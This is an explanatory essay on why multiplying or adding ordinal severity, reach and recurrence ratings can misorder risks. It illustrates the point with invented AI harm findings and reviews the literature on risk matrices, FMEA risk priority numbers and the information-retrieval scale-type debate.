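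This fits the theory, because the bottom of the scale now has a fixed meaning that relabelling can't change. Marichal and Mesiar show that when the ends of a scale stay fixed, a rule may behave differently at the ends than in between. For commensurate axes, Marichal and Mathonet mention one such rule, which gives the top score if any rating is at the top level and otherwise gives the minimum rating. Under this rule, A would get a 5, B and C a 2, and D a 1.

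A switch must be limited to two values, 0 and 1, though. Suppose the team allows a factor of 0.5 for findings that reproduce only some of the time, and A is one of them while C reproduces every time. A then scores 2.5 and C scores 2, so A ranks higher. If the team had numbered its severity levels from 3 to 7, A would score 3.5 and C would score 4, and the ranking would reverse. Multiplying by 0.5 makes sense only if the ratios between severity levels are meaningful. Even a true switch doesn't fix the rest of the formula. Multiplying a score built from severity, reach and recurrence by 0 or 1 removes some findings and leaves the rest in an order that still depends on the labels. Some AI scoring schemes use a true switch, and others use graded factors that look like one.

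### Quantities that can be multiplied

Multiplication has failed so far only because the ratings were ordinal. If every axis is a ratio scale with its own unit, multiplication is the rule that survives relabelling.

Suppose the team measures quantities for B and C instead of rating them. In B, the wrong tax deadline reached 40,000 users, a tenth of them missed the deadline, and each of those paid a $50 fine. In C, the wrong refund advice reached 6,000 users, a fifth acted on it, and each of those lost $90. Multiplying gives total losses of $200,000 for B and $108,000 for C. B's loss is about 1.9 times C's, and this ratio stays the same if the team counts users in thousands or money in euros.

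Adding the three quantities would make no sense, because the ranking would depend on the unit used to count users. Counting users individually, B's sum is 40,050.1 and C's is 6,090.2. Counting them in thousands, B's sum is 90.1 and C's is 96.2, so C moves ahead.

The general result says that if each input is a ratio scale whose unit can change independently, and the score is a ratio scale too, then a continuous combining function must be a product of powers:

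*M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *a* × *x*₁^*c*₁ × *x*₂^*c*₂ × … × *x*ₙ^*c*ₙ, with *a* above zero.

Marichal and Mesiar take this result from work by Aczél, Roberts and Rosenbaum published in 1986. Counting reach in single users instead of thousands multiplies every reach figure by 1,000. Since a change of unit may only rescale the score, it must multiply the score by a fixed factor, whatever the original reach. The same holds for every other multiple, each with its own factor. The only continuous functions of reach with this property are powers. Applying the argument to each axis in turn gives the product.

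*Determining merged relative scores* (1990) uses a weaker requirement, that the score only has to keep findings in the same order when the units change. The score must still be a product of powers, or a steadily rising or falling function of one. In *On the possible merging functions*, Aczél and Roberts (1989) studied how to merge several people's numerical judgements of one thing. They found that the arithmetic mean was the only possible function under many sets of conditions, and the geometric mean was the only one under even more.

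The theorem does not fix the exponents. For the total loss they are all 1, because "total loss" means the number of people times the probability times the loss per person. If the team used the square root of the number of users instead, perhaps because they felt the hundredth victim should add less than the first, B would score 1,000 and C about 1,394. Both formulas survive every change of unit, so choosing between them requires an argument about harm.

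The theorem doesn't rule out every sum either. It covers only formulas without constants that absorb a change of unit, and a weight can be such a constant. Pindex, an early air pollution index that Roberts and colleagues describe, divides the amount of each pollutant by the level at which it starts to do damage, then adds up the results. Changing the unit changes both numbers by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The weights greatly affect the result. Carbon monoxide made up more than half of emissions by mass, but just over 2% by Pindex. The index still assumes that five pollutants at 20% of their harmful levels are as bad as one at 100%, which Roberts and colleagues doubt.

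A weight can't do this for an ordinal axis such as severity. A price per person converts every additional person at the same rate, but severity levels have no common unit. The team would need a separate value for each level, and those values would amount to a new severity scale.

### Levels that multiply

Raters sometimes use levels that stand for ranges of a quantity, each ten times the one below, as on the Richter scale for earthquakes. The right way to combine such ratings is to add them, because the levels are logarithmic and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers. *What is a Ratio Scale?* describes the same method for finding a geometric mean, which is to average the logarithms of the numbers and then convert back.

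Suppose each level on all three of the team's axes represents ten times as much as the level below, so a rating of 1 stands for 1 unit, a 2 for 10 units, and a 5 for 10,000 units.

| Finding | Magnitudes multiplied | Result | Sum of ratings | Product of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 × 1 × 10 | 100,000 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 10 × 1,000 × 100 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 24 |
| C | 10 × 100 × 10 | 10,000 | 7 | 12 |
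| D | 1 × 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 6 | 6 |

Each extra point in the sum means ten times as much harm, so the sums put the findings in the right order. The products put C above A, although A's harm is ten times C's. A team that defines its levels as tenfold steps and then multiplies the ratings is multiplying logarithms, and the result doesn't correspond to any quantity of harm.

This works only if one step multiplies harm by the same factor on every axis. Suppose severity rises tenfold per level, but reach and recurrence only double. A's harm is then 10,000 × 1 × 2, or 20,000, and B's is 10 × 8 × 4, or 320. The sums are still 8 and 9, so B ranks first even though A is over 60 times worse. Weights can correct this, because the steps within each axis are still equal. If severity has a weight of 1, reach and recurrence each need a weight of about 0.3, the base-10 logarithm of 2.

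Unequal steps within an axis are harder to correct. If every step is again tenfold, except that the top severity level is a thousand times the level below it, A's harm becomes 10,000,000, ten times B's, but the sum still ranks B first. No weight fixes this in general, because a weight stretches every step on its axis equally. The casualty ranges in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues were unequal in this way.

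Levels that cover ranges also lose detail. If a reach of 3 means anything from 100 to just under 1,000 people, each rating can understate its quantity by a factor of nearly ten, and three ratings together by a factor of nearly a thousand. The finding with the higher sum is therefore guaranteed to be the greater harm only if the sums are at least three points apart. Of the team's four findings, only B and D are that far apart.

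## Does it matter if a score breaks the rules?

New labels can reorder the team's findings, but many statisticians would still let the team add and average its ratings. They have argued since the 1950s that a scale's type should not rule out any arithmetic. Psychologists have also found that crude sums often predict outcomes well.

### The case against forbidding arithmetic

The psychometrician Frederic Lord made the argument in a comic story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor runs a machine that sells shirt numbers to college football players. The numbers only identify the players, so they carry less information than ordinal ratings. The first-year players complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the numbers and finds that a fair machine would almost never produce such a low average. The professor protests that you can't average football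 numbers, and the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson (1993) argued that scale types mislead people because the type depends on the question as well as the data. In their example, guests at a reception get raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and ticket 126 wins. One guest checks whether her ticket matches, which treats the number as a name (nominal data). Another sees that he arrived too early to win, which uses the order. A third notices that there don't seem to be 126 people in the room, which uses the number as a count. An analyst who treated the ticket numbers only as nominal would have missed what the second and third guests noticed.

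David Hand (1996) described an *operational* view of measurement, in which a quantity is whatever a well-specified procedure produces. On this view, the team's form defines "risk score", just as a test might define "test intelligence". The score then has no hidden true value to misrepresent, so any arithmetic is allowed.

These arguments support the calculations, but the team also wants to draw a conclusion about harm. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), who study search engines, summarise Scholten and Borsboom's 2009 reanalysis of Lord's story in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*. In that reanalysis, the statistician's average can show whether the machine is biased, but it gives no information about the players.

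Harm ratings allow the same kind of inference. Suppose the team updates its AI judge, and the average severity rating for the same set of replies rises from 1.8 to 2.6. If the new judge rated like the old one, the two averages would be close whatever numbers the team assigned to the severity levels, so a large gap is evidence that the new judge rates differently. But the 0.8 doesn't measure how much more harmful the new judge rates the replies, because assigning different numbers to the levels would change the gap.

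The raffle guests could treat 126 as a count because they knew how the host had handed out the tickets. The team could likewise treat a reach of 4 as a quantity if it knew how many people that level covers. It doesn't know anything comparable about severity. On the operational view, "risk score" means only the output of the form, so a low score for encouragement of self-harm is no reason to delay fixing it. To justify the delay, the team needs separate evidence that the score tracks something it cares about.

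Ferrante and colleagues report that Hand thought scale type matters more when people test a hypothesis than when they look for one. By that standard, the team could use its multiplied scores to pick findings for a second look, but would need better grounds for using them to decide the order of repairs.

### What happened when researchers reran their results

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, had the same dispute and had data to test it on. They compare search engines by scoring each page of results and averaging the scores over many queries. One popular score, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so a page scores 1 if that result is first, 0.5 if it is second, 0.33 if it is third, and 0 if nothing relevant appears.

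The spacing of these values can determine which system wins. In an example from Ferrante and colleagues, system A puts the first relevant result in position 1 for one query and position 4 for another, while system B puts it in position 2 both times. A has the higher average reciprocal rank, 0.625 against 0.5. But if we average the positions instead, B wins, with an average of 2 against A's 2.5.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr argued that most such scores are not interval scales because their possible values are unevenly spaced, so they rescaled each score by its rank among the possible values. With three results per page, reciprocal rank can be 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, and the rescaled values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

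They then repeated comparisons from three rounds of TREC, a US programme for evaluating search systems. Precision, the share of results that are relevant, already has evenly spaced values, so rescaling changed none of its comparisons. Many comparisons based on reciprocal rank did change. In the 2017 round, with 75 systems and 30 results per page, a standard test on average scores found 285 pairs of systems that differed significantly. After rescaling, 203 of those pairs no longer differed significantly, and 2 new pairs did. Rescaling did not affect tests that use only the order of the reciprocal ranks.

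The headline figure, a change in about 25% of all such decisions, combines this effect with a second one, which arises because the number of relevant documents differs between queries. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, has evenly spaced values for any single query. The number of system pairs that differed significantly on recall in the same test still rose from 69 to 454, mostly because of this second effect. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which systems truly differ, so their results show how much the conclusions depend on the spacing, but not which spacing is right.

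Alistair Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, objects that people may average numbers if something outside the data justifies each value. For example, professors' ranks are ordinal, but a university pays a salary for each rank, and people routinely average those salaries. Similarly, reciprocal rank is a sound measure if users lose as much when the first relevant result slips from first place to second as when it disappears from second place. Rescaling replaces that judgement with another. For reciprocal rank, it implies that slipping from position 99 to 100 is as bad as slipping from 1 to 2, which Moffat finds implausible.

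In their reply, Ferrante and colleagues say that the salaries are not an interval scale either, so nobody can compute their mean. They rely on an axiom from measurement theory: for any two unequal gaps, some object must mark off the smaller gap inside the larger one. If the only salaries are $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week, no professor earns the $800 needed to mark off a $50 gap inside the $100 gap between $750 and $850. They also object that Moffat uses "meaningful" to mean "sensible" rather than in its technical sense.

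In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat (2023) answered with a quiz that asks for the average of eight salaries and reveals more about them with each question. By Moffat's account, Ferro confirmed by email that the average becomes inappropriate once we know that only four different salaries are available. Moffat points out that if the university also offered bonuses that filled the gaps between them, the same rule would presumably allow the same average, even if nobody received a bonus.

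Moffat has the better argument about salaries. The axiom matters when someone builds a scale from ranks alone, but money already has a scale. If one department pays more on average than another in dollars, it also pays more in euros, so the comparison passes the invariance test that Ferrante and colleagues defend.

Even spacing is also weak evidence of an interval scale if the researcher created it. The rescaling procedure spaces the search scores evenly, and the team's severity labels are evenly spaced because someone numbered them 1 to 5. Neither kind of spacing shows that the steps are equal for a user or a victim.

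The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Ferrante and colleagues say rescaling a score doesn't make it a more defensible measure of what users want, and they hope others will find better solutions. Moffat concedes that if someone is completely free to choose the numbers, "little interpretation can be placed on" the average. He also accepts that two ordinal ratings alone put one item above another only when the ratings don't conflict, which is the dominance rule.

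The team's form isn't based on anything like a payroll, so its products also fail Moffat's standard, but that standard suggests how to improve them. He accepts averaging referees' grades for conference papers if the organisers choose the number for each grade before they see the results and can argue for their choices. A team could do the same for severity by writing down, before scoring any findings, why level 5 is worth 100 and level 2 is worth 3, so that others could dispute the reasons.

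The argument affected peer review. Moffat reports that in November 2022 the organisers of a European conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that cast doubt on averages of reciprocal rank.

### When crude sums predict well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the best-known practical defence of crude scores in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A *proper* linear model weights each input so that the weighted sum predicts an outcome as well as possible, as regression does. An *improper* one sets the weights some other way, for example by rescaling the inputs to the same spread and weighting them equally.

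Equal weights sometimes predict better than weights fitted by regression. In one study, Dawes used information from graduate students' applications to predict how faculty would later rate them. The equal-weight sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for regression weights, tested on students whose data had not been used to set the weights, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements. Regression did better in a study that used a personality test to distinguish two groups of psychiatric patients, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

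Regression weights partly fit the accidents of a small sample, while equal weights can't. The exact weights also matter little when the inputs rise and fall together. Suppose severity and reach have the same spread and a correlation of *r*. The correlation between their plain sum and a sum with weights *a* and *b* is

(*a* + *b*) √(1 + *r*) / √(2(*a*² + *b*² + 2*abr*)).

If one weight is double the other and *r* is 0.5, the correlation between the two sums is 0.98, so they are almost interchangeable. But across the team's four findings, *r* is −0.84 with the labels 1 to 5, because the most severe finding reaches the fewest people, and the correlation between the sums falls to 0.66. These four findings are invented, so they aren't evidence about AI harms in general, but the weights will matter for any team whose most severe findings also affect the fewest people.

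If all five severity levels are equally common, the labels 1 to 5 correlate at 0.98 with their squares and at 0.86 with the labels 1, 3, 10, 30, 100. Either correlation might be high enough for predicting an average tendency. Yet switching to the last set of labels moved encouragement of self-harm from third place to first. A correlation over many cases can stay high while a few cases move a long way, and a team that ranks harms may care most about those few.

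Dawes's defence depends on two conditions. First, more of each input must go with more of the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. This is plausible for severity, reach and recurrence, since a harm that is worse, more widespread or more frequent is a bigger problem. Second, there must be an outcome to check the sum against, such as the later faculty ratings.

A team can often check its scores against real outcomes when harms are frequent and mild. It could count complaints about wrong refund advice, or fines for filing late after users were given the wrong tax deadline, and see whether its scores predict them. This is seldom possible for rare, severe harms. If one in 10,000 conversations with at-risk users led to a serious injury, the team would have to follow up about 100,000 such conversations to observe ten injuries, and it should fix the behaviour long before then. The evidence for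 crude sums is therefore weakest for the findings where a wrong ranking would do the most harm.

Dawes also defended equal weights for choosing a bullet for the Denver police, where there was no outcome to predict. Experts judged how well each bullet would stop a suspect and how much injury it would do, and equal weights balanced the competing aims. That can be a fair compromise if the people involved agree to it. But it is an agreement about values, and the success of equal weights at predicting grades does not support it.

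### Testing a ranking with random labels

Stephen Robertson, another search researcher, proposed a check that doesn't require settling the argument. In a passage that Ferrante and colleagues quote, he suggests testing whether a conclusion stays the same whatever transformation we apply to the scores. If it is easy to find a transformation that changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the assumed spacing. Robertson had seen a technique for expanding queries appear helpful under one way of averaging search scores and harmful under another.

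Anyone with a spreadsheet can apply this idea to a composite score:

1. For each axis, draw as many random numbers between 0 and 1 as it has levels, and sort them. The smallest becomes the label for the lowest level, and so on up.
2. Recompute every composite score with the new labels.
3. Note which pairs of findings have changed order since the original ranking.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times and report how often each pair changed order.

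The result depends on how the random numbers are drawn, so it helps to run the test in at least two ways. One alternative is to divide 1 by each random number before sorting. This often makes the top level many times larger than the others, which is plausible for severity. For the team's products, the table gives the shares that the counts approach as the number of draws grows.

| Pair | Original order | Order reversed, even draws | Order reversed, 1 divided by each draw |
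|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B above A | 17% | 60% |
| A and C | C above A | 40% | 89% |
| A and D | A above D | 33% | 7% |
| B and C | B above C | 0% | 0% |
| B and D | B above D | 0% | 0% |
| C and D | C above D | 0% | 0% |

The order never changes in the three pairs where one finding dominates the other, but every comparison with A is unstable. With even draws, encouragement of self-harm comes first 17% of the time and last a third of the time, while with the other method it comes first 60% of the time.

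These percentages depend on how someone chose to draw the labels, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either method, so the percentages are not probabilities that A is the worse harm. The test can still show the team which comparisons need more evidence and how much a particular piece of evidence would help.

Suppose the raters agree that a level 5 harm is at least ten times as bad as a level 2 harm. The team can then discard every draw that contradicts this judgement, which leaves only roughly 520 of the 10,000 even draws, or about 5%. A ranks above C in 87% of these, up from 40%, and above B in 70%, up from 17%. The team would have to ask its raters for this judgement, because the form didn't include it.

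## How often do risk matrices and multiplied ratings get the order wrong?

The random-label test can show that a ranking is unstable, but not which ranking is right. To check that, we need risks with known likelihoods and losses, so that we can compare the order of their ratings with the order of their average losses. A *rank reversal* occurs when a score puts two items in the opposite order to the quantity it should track. Engineers have studied rank reversals mostly in two tools, the risk matrix and the risk priority number.

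### How a matrix reverses two risks

A *risk matrix* is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity. Its designers divide likelihood and severity into bands and colour each cell, usually green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to watch and red for risks that need action. Many designers also number the bands and multiply the two numbers. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) does this to rank attacks on a healthcare system built on a language model.

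Oil companies use matrices heavily. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a trade journal's summary of a 2014 paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives some typical bands. A likelihood of 1% to 5% is in the second band, and anything over 40% scores 6. A loss of $100,000 to $250,000 is in the second band, and one of $5 million to $20 million scores 5. Here are two invented risks that fall into those bands:

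| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Product of ratings | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small spill | 45% | $110,000 | 6 × 2 = 12 | $49,500 |
| Well failure | 4% | $18 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | $720,000 |

The spill ranks first, although the average loss from the well failure is more than 14 times as large. The well failure would cost about 160 times as much as the spill, but it is rated 5 and the spill is rated 2.

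Bands also hide any difference between losses in the same band, which critics call *range compression*. In this scheme every loss above $20 million scores 6, so a $21 million loss gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

A risk matrix can put two risks in the wrong order even when no ratings are multiplied. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example in which two fuel leaks are rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency level, but each one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one.

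Cox, Babayev and Huber (2005), in *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems*, studied systems that rate the risks of giving antibiotics to animals as high, medium or low. They showed that even systems that meet conditions found in real guidance documents can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and can give the same label to risks that differ by many orders of magnitude. If most risks are small and a few are large, the ratings may be useless to a decision-maker because they can't reliably identify the large ones.

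In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) compares two biological agents, each scored from 1 to 6 on three properties, where 1 and 2 mean low, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 and 6 high. The first agent scores 3, 3, 6 and the second 4, 4, 4. By their labels, the first agent is worse, because it has two mediums and a high while the second has three mediums. The sums tie at 12. The products are 54 and 64, which makes the second agent worse. (Rozell prints the first product as 36, which doesn't affect the order.) The correct ranking depends on how the three properties combine to cause harm, which the labels don't show.

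### What a consistent matrix must look like

If some errors are unavoidable, a designer might at least insist that red risks are always larger than green ones. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what follows from this and two similar demands. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the risk is their product. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the reasoning. The three axioms are:

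- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: if likelihood and severity both rise gradually, a risk can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- *Consistent colouring*: cells that cover similar risks get the same colour. A grid can't meet this demand in full, so Cox applies it only to red and green.

Weak consistency alone rules out a red cell that shares an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers severities from 0.25 to 0.5, the red cell beside it covers 0.5 to 0.75, and both cover likelihoods from 0.5 to 0.75. A harm with severity 0.49 and likelihood 0.74 is rated green, with a risk of 0.36. A harm with severity 0.51 and likelihood 0.51 is rated red, although its risk is only 0.26. The same reversal happens along any shared edge, because curves of equal risk slope down across it.

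A red cell also cannot be in the bottom row or the leftmost column, because those cells include likelihoods or severities close to zero and so contain risks smaller than some in the green corner. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

With all three axioms, the whole bottom row and leftmost column must be green, and the second row and second column can't contain any red. For a three-colour matrix with four equal bands on each axis, only one colouring is left:

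| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | Severity 0.25–0.5 | Severity 0.5–0.75 | Severity 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5–0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25–0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

A 24% chance of the worst possible outcome is green in this matrix. That rating is correct if only the average loss matters, since a risk of 0.24 is smaller than any risk in a red cell. But few safety teams would accept it, and it suggests that four equal bands are too coarse for rare disasters.

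The team's form has the same problem. If the team drew a five-by-five matrix of severity against recurrence, finding A (encouragement of self-harm) would be in the second row because its recurrence is 2. Under Cox's axioms it could not be red, even though it has the highest possible severity. The team could reject this by arguing that severity 5 is far more than one equal step above severity 4, but then it would have to estimate how much more.

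Many published matrices don't follow these rules. Thomas and his co-authors examined 30 petroleum engineering papers that recommend matrices. According to JPT, most had inconsistent colours, with some red cells covering smaller risks than some yellow cells.

### How many pairs come out in the right order?

Even in a well-coloured matrix like the one above, only comparisons between red and green risks are certain to be right. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, these make up 22% of random pairs, or 12% in the three-by-three version, which has one red cell and five green ones. Cox writes that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare even fewer random pairs, for example less than 10%.

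Of the other pairs, some tie, some come out in the wrong order, and many come out in the right order without any guarantee. We can calculate the shares for the simplest matrix, which splits each axis at 0.5 and colours a risk red if likelihood and severity are both high, green if both are low, and yellow otherwise. The table compares two cases. In one, likelihood and severity are unrelated, and both are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other, more severe harms are less likely, with severity spread evenly from 0 to 0.75 and likelihood equal to 0.75 minus severity.

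| Relation between likelihood and severity | Right order | Wrong order | Same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 57.7% | 4.8% | 37.5% |
| Likelihood = 0.75 − severity | 0% | 44.4% | 55.6% |

If the team breaks ties by tossing a coin, it gets 76% of pairs right when the two axes are unrelated, but only 28% when severe harms are rarer. Tossing a coin for every pair would get 50% right, so in the second case the matrix is worse than chance.

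The matrix can get the order wrong here because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. A harm with severity 0.35 and likelihood 0.4 has a risk of 0.14, but it is green because both numbers are below 0.5. A harm with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 has a risk of only 0.035, but it is yellow because its severity is high. This case is extreme because every risk lies exactly on the line where severity and likelihood sum to 0.75, but it has the same form as Cox's own example.

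Severity and frequency may often be negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that organisations work hardest to prevent their most serious harms, which makes those harms rarer. They tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood in Canada and found a rank correlation of −0.81 between severity and frequency.

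The matrix did better than Cox's example would suggest. Infections with a worse colour had higher calculated risks. The Epstein-Barr virus was yellow with a risk of 90, while the TT virus was green with a risk of 3. Range compression was severe, with green infections having risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. The researchers found a reversal only after adding four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. Two of these were yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, lower than the green TT virus's risk of 3.

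That is encouraging for matrices, but the calculated risks used to test the matrix also depend on judgments of severity. The researchers rated each infection's severity from 10 to 100,000 in tenfold steps. With those ratings, cytomegalovirus has a risk of 40 and HIV a risk of 0.1, because cytomegalovirus was 400,000 times as common in donors and HIV was rated only 1,000 times as severe.

Nobody seems to have measured how often risk matrices rank a smaller risk above a larger one in ordinary use. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that she knows of no scientific evaluation of their accuracy or predictive power. Thomas and his co-authors found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

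### The risk priority number

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process can fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch). They multiply the three ratings to get the *risk priority number* (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

The 1,000 combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. The value 60 comes from 24 combinations. One is severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 3, which could be a rare but fatal failure. Another is severity 2, occurrence 10 and detection 3, which could be a constant nuisance. The team's form has the same weakness, with 125 combinations but only 30 products. Finding A scores 10, the same as a mildly insulting tone with a reach of 2 and a recurrence of 5.

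Multiplication also favours middling ratings. Three ratings of 4 give an RPN of 64, which puts an unremarkable failure above the rare fatal one at 60. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) applies FMEA to radiotherapy with particle beams, but warns that a larger RPN need not mean a higher risk, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low. It also warns that averaging different raters' scores isn't justified.

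How much a one-step change in a rating changes the product depends on the other ratings. Raising severity from 9 to 10 adds 1 point if the other ratings are both 1, and 100 points if they are both 10. This can distort the choice of repairs as well as the ranking. Suppose a failure has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detection of 10, for an RPN of 200. Lowering occurrence by one level halves the RPN to 100, while lowering detection by one level only reduces it to 180. The difference comes from where the two ratings are on their scales, but engineers might take it as evidence that preventing the failure is a better investment than detecting it.

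Krisper adds that the severity scale mixes annoyances, lost functions and threats to safety, and asks why a hazard should count as less severe because someone can detect it. The second objection is weaker, because if inspectors catch nine faults in ten before the product ships, they do prevent most of the harm. It therefore makes sense to multiply by the probability that a fault escapes, but a detection rating from 1 to 10 isn't that probability.

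In 2019 two car industry trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group in the US and the VDA in Germany, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with an *Action Priority* table. Their main objection was that the RPN gives severity, occurrence and detection equal weight, so very different failures can get the same number. The table assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority, and gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. When the priority is high, engineers must either improve the controls or record why the existing ones are adequate.

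Changing the labels can't change the results of such a table, but the table sorts 1,000 combinations into only three groups and doesn't rank them within a group. For example, the rare fatal failure gets a low priority, and so does a failure with three ratings of 4. The people who wrote the table also used their own judgement to choose its entries.

### Design choices that change the ranking

Thomas and his co-authors found that the direction of the scale can change how risks rank when their ratings are multiplied. Of the 30 papers they examined, 25 gave worse risks higher numbers and five gave them lower numbers.

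The team can see this by reversing its rating scales, so that 1 is the worst level and 5 the mildest. The ratings for finding A, encouragement of self-harm, change from 5, 1, 2 to 1, 5, 4, and their product becomes 20. The other products are 24 for B (the wrong tax deadline), 48 for C (the wrong refund advice) and 60 for D (the insulting tone). The lowest product is now the worst, so the order is A, B, C, D, and A has moved from third place to first. Adding the ratings would give the same order in both directions. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which reversing the scale changed whether severe losses or blowout prevention had priority.

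The cutoffs between bands can also change the ranking. In the oil example, the well failure's 4% likelihood fell in the 1% to 5% band. If the designers had ended that band at 3%, its likelihood rating would have been 3 instead of 2. Its product would have risen from 10 to 15, above the spill's 12, with no change in the risk itself. According to JPT, there are no well-established rules for setting the bands.

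The choice of formula can also change the order. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army matrix that rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequences from 1 to 4, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Wall says the weighted ratings are multiplied, but the scores in the cells are weighted sums. In a product, the weights would multiply every score by 0.24 and leave the order unchanged. In the sum, a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8 and a likely but marginal harm scores 2.4. Multiplying the unweighted ratings gives 4 and 6, which reverses their order.

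Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, several of which concern multiplying ratings. If a scale starts at 0, a single zero makes the whole product zero. A slight change in a risk near a cutoff can move it from level 2 to level 1, which halves its product. If one axis has tenfold steps and the other has equal steps, the product treats a step on either axis as the same kind of change. Krisper concludes that people should use ranges and probabilities instead of matrices. This would remove the arithmetic problems, but others on the list also affect quantitative methods, including forgotten causes and long delays before anyone learns whether an assessment was right.

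### The case for using matrices anyway

The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks they miss the purpose of a matrix. He argues that a matrix helps people discuss risks and decide which need attention, and that managers should choose the remedies on other grounds. For him, it hardly matters whether a risk in the top ten is third or fourth.

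He gives the example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first rate a minor injury from slipping as unlikely, then check the records and find more than seven such accidents in ten years. They raise the rating, but it is still low. The company should fix the pipe anyway, because a plumber costs little. The assessors learned a useful fact through the discussion, and the final decision depended on the cost of the repair, which wasn't in the matrix.

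This is a good argument for holding the meeting but a weaker one for using the scores. Talbot also says that adding and multiplying the two ratings give the same results for practical purposes. That is nearly true on a five-by-five matrix, where the two methods put only 4 of the 300 pairs of cells in opposite orders. But all four pairs compare a cell rated 5 and 1 with a cell rated 2 and 3, so the disagreements can affect the cases that safety teams worry about most, including the worst severity at the lowest likelihood.

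Talbot notes that Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and explaining the judgements in them, rather than banning them. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them. That may be difficult in an AI company whose software automatically sorts findings by score.

Better design can prevent many reversals. Primatech's *Use of Risk Matrices in Process Safety*, which refers readers to a 2016 article by Paul Baybutt, advises designers to know which model of risk their matrix uses and to map its levels onto that model carefully. In the oil example, risk is likelihood times loss. The well failure's cell covers likelihoods of 1% to 5% and losses of $5 million to $20 million, so its average losses run from $50,000 to $1 million. The spill's cell runs from about $40,000 to $250,000. A designer who worked this out would rank the well failure's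 cell above the spill's instead of below it. Some individual pairs would still be in the wrong order because the ranges overlap.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows designers to label each cell with an expected rate of harm, such as £45,000 a year. These labels can be compared and added like other sums of money if the estimates behind them are sound.

Another improvement is to use bands that grow by a constant factor, which can cover both common and very rare events. The 2017 UK National Risk Register, a public list of threats to the country, used five likelihood bands, each covering chances about five times as high as the one before. If severity also had five fivefold bands, both scales would be logarithmic, so designers could add the levels. Each cell would cover a 25-fold range of risk, and one cell would always contain larger risks than another if its two levels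 added up to at least two more. This rule settles the order of 190 of the 300 pairs of cells. The guarantee doesn't hold for the register itself, because its lowest likelihood band has no lower limit and its impact levels are only ordinal.

The car safety standard ISO 26262 also adds levels. According to Krisper, engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability on roughly logarithmic scales, and the sum determines how strict the safety requirements are. A total of 10 leads to the strictest class. A total of 9 leads to the next one down, which can halve the development effort. Vague boundaries between levels can therefore change how much work is required. One exposure level means "a few times a year" and the next means "once a month or more often", so engineers could disagree about which level applies to an event that happens six times a year.

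Readers of a matrix may not realise that its levels multiply. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. Participants answered 18 questions comparing invented flood risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. In the first experiment, people shown a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people shown a short paragraph of text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not significant.

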